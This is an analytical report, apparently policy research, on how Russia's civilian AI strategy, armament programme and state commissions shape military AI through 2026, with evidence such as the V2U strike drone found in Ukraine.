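A civilian strategy can still help the armed forces a good deal, most obviously by training AI specialists. An engineer who has learned to make a camera recognise lorries for a delivery company can do similar work for a drone manufacturer. If Russia reaches its target of 15,500 AI graduates a year, arms companies will have about five times as many to recruit from as in 2022, but will have to compete for them with Sberbank, Yandex and employers abroad.

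Data is harder to transfer from civilian to military use. The 2019 strategy calls for public collections of speech, weather, industrial and video-surveillance data. Speech data could help software transcribe intercepted radio traffic, and weather data helps drone operators. None of these collections would include images of a camouflaged tank seen from above through smoke. Zatsarinny lists ways of collecting and protecting training and test data among the current priorities for AI in defence and security, so the civilian platforms evidently do not meet military needs.

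The same servers can train civilian and military models if the military's data is allowed to leave its own networks. Data centres built under the strategy therefore add to national capacity, but secret work may need separate machines. Zatsarinny also lists high-performance computing and trusted hardware for weapons among the things Russia still has to create.

The civilian strategy has helped least with chips. The 2019 goal was for Russian processors to match foreign ones by 2024, but that year Decree 124 listed dependence on imported hardware as a problem. Civilian policy has not solved the shortage of powerful processors, which affects both civilian companies and arms manufacturers that want them for drones.

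Russia's civilian AI sector is also fairly small. Zatsarinny reports that Russia ranked 31st of 89 countries in the 2024 Global AI Index, published by the British company Tortoise Media, including 7th for government strategy but 52nd for commercial activity. He also puts Russia's share of the world's AI publications at 1.5%. These measures miss secret work and may undercount research in Russian, but they suggest that the state has been better at writing AI policy than at building an industry the armed forces could draw on.

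Rules for testing may also help military projects. According to the national AI portal, Russia approved 100 national AI standards between 2021 and 2024, in fields such as transport and health care, and set up 11 trial legal regimes for unmanned transport and medicine. Putin also told the government to open more areas for testing unmanned aircraft. Companies could use experience gained there in military projects, although the armed forces would still have to certify the equipment themselves.

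### The strategy in 2026

The amended strategy is still in force in late 2026, and officials have built new institutions and plans around it. The data economy project has been running since 2025. In June 2025, www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025) reported that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko would coordinate a new centre to pick out successful AI projects and copy them elsewhere. At Sberbank's AI Journey conference, Putin called for a national task force on generative AI. He argued that foreign-made language models can influence whole populations, according to Digital Watch's *Kremlin launches new push for domestic AI development*. Zatsarinny's summary of Putin's position adds that defence and security bodies should use only Russian-made AI, which goes further than the published strategy does on the subject.

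On 10 April 2026, about six weeks after creating the presidential AI commission, Putin met officials and technology companies to discuss how to speed up the use of AI. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) places the meeting in the Kremlin. Zatsarinny places it in Crimea, most likely because he took his account from a Crimean edition of the news agency RIA Novosti. Putin ordered the government and the regions to write a national plan for 2027 to 2030, with the aim of having AI in use in every field by 2030. No approved text is publicly known, but the plan would be closer to a roadmap than the strategy is if it gives particular agencies tasks and deadlines. "Every field" could include defence, though the only examples Zatsarinny gives are the economy and education.

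Russia also passed its first general law on AI that summer. The March draft had allowed only Russian citizens to develop "sovereign" and "national" models, and only in Russia with data collected there. Zatsarinny reports that companies feared their costs would rise by 20 to 40%. On 8 July the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted a softer version. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a framework meant mainly to encourage developers. Interfax (2026) reported that the published law kept the two categories of model and required data processing for them to take place in Russia. It is unclear whether the law still excludes defence and security.

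No known decree has amended the strategy since February 2024. If the rule about revising it every three years still applies, the next version is due in early 2027, when the new plan and the next State Armament Programme begin.

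## How AI enters weapons programmes, and who decides

Officials say the State Armament Programme for 2027 to 2036 will make wide use of AI. On 18 September 2026, less than four months before the programme was due to begin, the Military-Industrial Commission was still discussing a draft. In several published remarks on the programme since the spring of 2025, Putin and Defence Minister Andrei Belousov have described AI as part of other weapons and command systems and have not listed it as a separate category alongside nuclear forces or air defence.

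### What officials said in 2025

Putin's fullest known remarks on AI at the Commission date from 23 April 2025. According to the Kremlin transcript, he called for more "protected domestic software and AI products" in automated battle command systems, which help commanders follow a battle and direct their units. He remarked that AI now came up at every meeting on every subject, but said that whoever used it first in war would have "huge advantages on the battlefield". He also wanted a group of satellites for reconnaissance and jam-resistant communications, to complete a real-time command system. He discussed drones separately, without linking them to AI. The forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and still needed more.

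On 11 and 12 June 2025 Putin held a meeting on the armament programme. Belousov and some other members of the Commission attended, but it was not a Commission session. TASS's *IN BRIEF*, a digest of Putin's opening speech, covers nuclear forces, ground forces, aviation, the navy, staffing and exports, and does not mention AI. Euromaidan Press' *ISW*, an article drawing on the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, reports that he wanted AI deeply embedded in military systems. The two accounts do not conflict, because TASS covered only highlights from the first day.

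The Commission met again on 19 September 2025, at an artillery works in Perm. Its agenda included the draft programme, its funding, and the appointment of general designers and heads of "priority technological areas". Putin's published remarks do not mention AI, but the Kremlin transcript ends with his introduction, so members may have discussed it afterwards. One of the new heads may be responsible for AI, but the transcript does not include their names or areas.

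On 17 December, Belousov said that high-priority systems would take almost half of the finalized programme's spending, according to TASS's *Parameters of state armament program for 2027-2036 finalized*. He listed strategic nuclear forces, space systems, air defence, communications, electronic warfare and control systems, unmanned and robotic systems, and weapons based on fundamentally new technologies. He did not list AI, although it could be used in almost all of these systems. "Control systems" probably include the command software that Putin had asked for in April.

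Nine days later the Kremlin released briefing materials for another of Putin's meetings on the programme. They repeated Belousov's list and added a plan to "make wide use of innovative technologies, including Artificial Intelligence", according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025). This is the strongest official statement so far about AI in the programme, but it is only a statement of intent, with no funding figure or named weapon. The materials also promised "special attention" to ground forces, the nuclear triad (missiles on land, at sea and on aircraft), air defence and arms exports, according to TASS's *Russia plans to upgrade nuclear triad through 2036*.

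### The September 2026 draft

At the Commission's session of 18 September 2026, Putin again put nuclear forces first. Vesti's *Putin reveals priorities of the new state armament programme* (2026) quotes him as calling the nuclear triad an unconditional priority and air defence another very important area. He promised special attention to unmanned systems and precision weapons. Lenta.ru's *Putin describes the new state armament programme* (2026) reports that AI was mentioned as one of the worldwide trends in military technology that the programme's drafters had to take into account.

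Putin mentioned AI once more, in a sentence that RIA Novosti's *Putin: armament programmes will continue introducing AI* (2026) quotes in full. He said work on advanced digital technologies and AI would continue as the "programmes under consideration" went ahead. Izvestia's *Putin holds meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2026) reported that the Commission had two drafts before it that day, one for the armament programme and one for a separate programme to develop the defence industry. Some of the AI he had in mind may therefore be for factories, where it could help to plan production or find faulty parts, rather than for weapons.

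On the public evidence, AI ranks below nuclear forces, air defence and drones as a stated priority. This ranking does not show whether AI will get less money than the others, because a drone that recognises vehicles is listed as a drone, and an air-defence radar with AI software as air defence. Nobody without access to the secret text can work out AI's share. Progress is equally hard to measure. Putin said in June 2025 that 95% of the weapons in the strategic nuclear forces were modern, but neither he nor Belousov has published a comparable figure for AI.

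One of Belousov's planning principles could help AI indirectly. He said in a speech that the new programme starts from what the forces should be able to do, whereas earlier ones started from numbers of weapons. Better software can make an existing drone or command post more useful without adding to the count, so planners who count only equipment have little reason to pay for it. The speech alone does not show whether the ministry actually plans this way.

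Putin is not known to have approved the programme since the September session. In December 2025 officials described its "parameters", probably the main priorities and spending limits, as ready for approval, but nine months later the full document was still a draft. He may have signed it since without an announcement. If not, he has until the end of December 2026 to do so on schedule, though earlier programmes have slipped by years.

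Money may be part of the difficulty. *Russia's military budget for 2026* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that slowing growth and continued high inflation had made the federal budget for 2026 to 2028 unusually hard to draft. The budget plans for lower military spending in the coming years. SIPRI also notes that the Ministry of Defence is newly concerned with cost-effectiveness and is changing what it buys as the fighting in Ukraine evolves. A tighter budget could delay an expensive command network but favour software for cheap drones.

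### The Ministry of Defence's own machinery

The Ministry of Defence presumably settles much of the detail about military AI before the Commission sees it. Reports from 2022 describe an AI department inside the ministry and a concept for developing and using weapons that contain AI, though the department's founding date and the concept's exact wording are unconfirmed. Both date from Shoigu's time as minister, so they are weak evidence of who handles AI under Belousov. Such a concept would be more specific about weapons than the national AI strategy, which leaves out defence, but it would not provide funding.

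Belousov's best-known change is a separate drone force. Reuters' *Russia's Putin calls for quick development of drone forces* (2025) reported that he proposed it in late 2024 and aimed to have it by the third quarter of 2025. At the June 2025 meeting, Putin said that Russia was already building these troops as a separate branch of the military and that he wanted them deployed as soon as possible, according to TASS's *Russia to form drone troops as separate branch of the military* (2025). A branch with its own commanders could press for software that keeps a drone on target after jamming cuts the radio link, without going through commanders who also want tanks and artillery.

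The ministry's arrangements are apparently still changing. On 5 December 2026 Putin told young scientists in St Petersburg that the ministry was updating existing structures and starting new lines of work, above all ones that use AI. He said this applied to commanding troops and to the "search for new means" of warfare. RIA Novosti went further in the opening line of *Putin notes the use of AI in the Russian armed forces* (2026), reporting that AI was already being used to create such means. Putin himself described work in progress and named no department, weapon or deadline.

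He has mentioned command of troops more consistently than any other use of AI, in April 2025 and December 2026. It was also a main theme of the ministry's 2018 conference.

### The presidential AI commission

The presidential AI commission, which Putin created by decree on 26 February 2026, has a different job. TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* gives the decree's purpose as improving policy for developing AI and introducing it into "sectors of the economy, the social sphere and public administration". This does not mention defence, and while "public administration" might cover the Ministry of Defence's paperwork, it is unlikely to cover its weapons.

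The commission coordinates federal agencies, the central bank and regional authorities. It must also propose measures to give Russia technological leadership in AI, including measures on large general-purpose models, computing capacity, and the chips and electricity it needs. The armed forces need most of these things too, so the commission could considerably affect military AI even if it never discusses weapons.

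The commission's co-chairs are Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration who was economy minister when the 2019 strategy appeared. Meduza lists Belousov among the members, along with Alexander Bortnikov, director of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the ministers of finance, economic development and digital development, the presidential aide Alexey Dyumin, Sberbank's Gref and the former Yandex executive Tigran Khudaverdyan. The commission must also analyse the "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinate the response, which is a sufficient reason to include Bortnikov. Belousov's ministry is a large potential user of AI and competes with civilian agencies for chips and specialists.

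The commission held its second meeting on 15 July 2026. Photo captions in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) name both co-chairs, Gref, Khudaverdyan, three ministers, the governor of Moscow Region and Tatyana Kim, head of the online marketplace Wildberries. This list suggests the meeting was about business and regional government. The captions do not name Belousov or Bortnikov, but some photographs show unnamed participants, so either could have been there.

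Several people link the AI commission to the Military-Industrial Commission. Belousov and Dyumin belong to both, and Alikhanov, another member of the Military-Industrial Commission, attended the AI commission's July meeting. Finance Minister Anton Siluanov and Bortnikov are probably also members of the Military-Industrial Commission, since the holders of their posts were members in early 2018. This comparison relies on the 2018 membership and the 2024 additions, so it may miss later changes.

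Some officials who review weapons plans also sit on the AI commission, so they hear about civilian AI policy and can raise military needs when the commission discusses chips or data centres. This overlap does not show that the AI commission decides anything about weapons. Most of the shared members are there because of their posts; the finance minister, for example, is needed on almost any important government body. The two commissions differ more clearly in their leadership, since neither Grigorenko nor Oreshkin, who lead the AI commission, has Putin's power to give orders to the defence minister.

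The government announced the AI Development Center on 9 June 2025. Grigorenko also oversees it, so it is easy to confuse with the presidential AI commission.

| Body | Created | Leadership | Published job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military-Industrial Commission | 2006; directly under the president since 2014 | Putin | Coordinating weapons development and supply |
| AI Development Center | June 2025, under the government | Grigorenko | Coordinating federal and regional AI programmes |
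| Presidential AI commission | February 2026, under the president | Grigorenko and Oreshkin | AI policy for the economy, the social sphere and public administration |

Some analysts see a military purpose behind the centre. Stepanenko, Trach and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025*, an ISW report, that the Kremlin was centralising control over AI innovations, "likely" to put them into military drones. The military purpose is their inference. In their account of the announcement, Grigorenko spoke of a common approach to AI development and legal limits on developers to keep projects safe, and did not mention drones or the armed forces. The centre could still help the military by finding useful civilian projects, but there is no public evidence that it has.

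### Evidence of results

Earlier studies by Edmonds and colleagues for the American research organisation CNA (2021) and by Zysk (2023) between them gave several reasons to expect slow progress: sanctions, dependence on foreign chips, a shortage of skilled people and bureaucracy. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of this, but it also shows that AI reached the battlefield despite these obstacles.

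The best-documented case is a strike drone called the V2U. On 9 June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate reported that Russian forces were using it towards Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. The directorate said that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself. According to Stepanenko, Trach and colleagues, it carries a Chinese Leetop minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a small module from the American company Nvidia for running AI on robots and other devices. The drone has only one satellite-navigation module, which the directorate took as a sign that its makers had stopped relying on satellite signals because of Ukrainian jamming. It probably navigates by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the area. An operator can also steer it over the mobile phone network, through a modem that accepts Ukrainian SIM cards.

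The computer, the modem and the other parts are physical evidence that Russia can obtain capable AI hardware and fit it into a weapon, but they do not show how well the software works. The same computer could run a drone that steers towards anything shaped like a lorry or one that reliably tells a military lorry from a civilian one. The claim about choosing targets comes from the intelligence service of a country at war with Russia, and the report gives no success rate.

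On 18 June 2025, nine days after the first find, Ukrainian forces discovered the debris of a Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. It had an advanced camera, a computer capable of running AI and a radio link to an operator. *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 27, 2025* (Stepanenko, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) judged that Russia "may have" been testing a new Iranian-made version. If so, the find is stronger evidence of Iranian engineering than of Russian AI. The radio link suggests that a person could still control the drone in flight.

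Sanctions failed to keep an American AI module out of Russia's V2U drone. But the drone depended on that module and on a Chinese computer, engine, batteries and other parts, so the earlier warnings about reliance on foreign technology still hold. Oleh Aleksandrov, a spokesman for Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, said in June 2025 that Russia depended critically on Chinese components for its drones, and that Chinese manufacturers avoided sanctions by changing company names and using shell companies. Less than two months before the V2U report, Putin had called for domestic AI products in command systems, but at least one weapon was still far from meeting that goal.

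It is also unclear how common such drones are. Aleksandrov put Russian production at more than 30,000 long-range drones in 2025 and two million small ones a year, but did not say how many carry AI computers. ISW judged that Russia had been developing more drones with machine vision in spring 2025 and used more of them that May. Russian forces were also flying more drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt. Without AI, the cable solves part of the problem that the V2U's software is meant to solve.

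The complaint about training that Zatsarinny and Ivanov made in 2025 still supports the older studies on skilled people. Bureaucracy is harder to judge. In April 2025 Putin told the Commission to adapt weapons "without bureaucratic delays" and not to reject designers' proposals hastily, which suggests he thought officials were still causing delays and dismissing proposals too quickly. In Perm that September he thanked the "people's defence industry", meaning small and medium-sized businesses and technology companies that help to create and improve weapons. Such companies appear to have more opportunity to contribute than the ten-point plan offered them. By contrast, *Russia's military-industrial complex*, from the Stockholm Centre for Eastern European Studies (SCEEUS), reports that more than 400 large enterprises passed into state control between 2023 and 2025.

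Official claims of success are the weakest evidence. On 28 October 2026, First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov credited new factory equipment, digital tools and AI with raising output and improving products for the war, according to Vedomosti's *Manturov links better weapons to digitalisation and AI* (2026). Output has grown since the war began, but new machines, longer shifts and more money could explain most of that. Nobody can isolate AI's contribution without figures from factories that use it and factories that do not.

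The V2U was in use about a year and a half before the 2027–2036 armament programme was due to start, so at least some AI reached the front without it. The ministry may have bought the V2U under the previous programme or through a faster wartime contract, or a company may have developed it with its own money and offered it to the forces. The Ukrainian findings describe its parts in detail but do not identify who ordered it. Large systems such as a national command network need satellites, secure communications and years of funding, which makes the armament programme and the Commission much harder to bypass.
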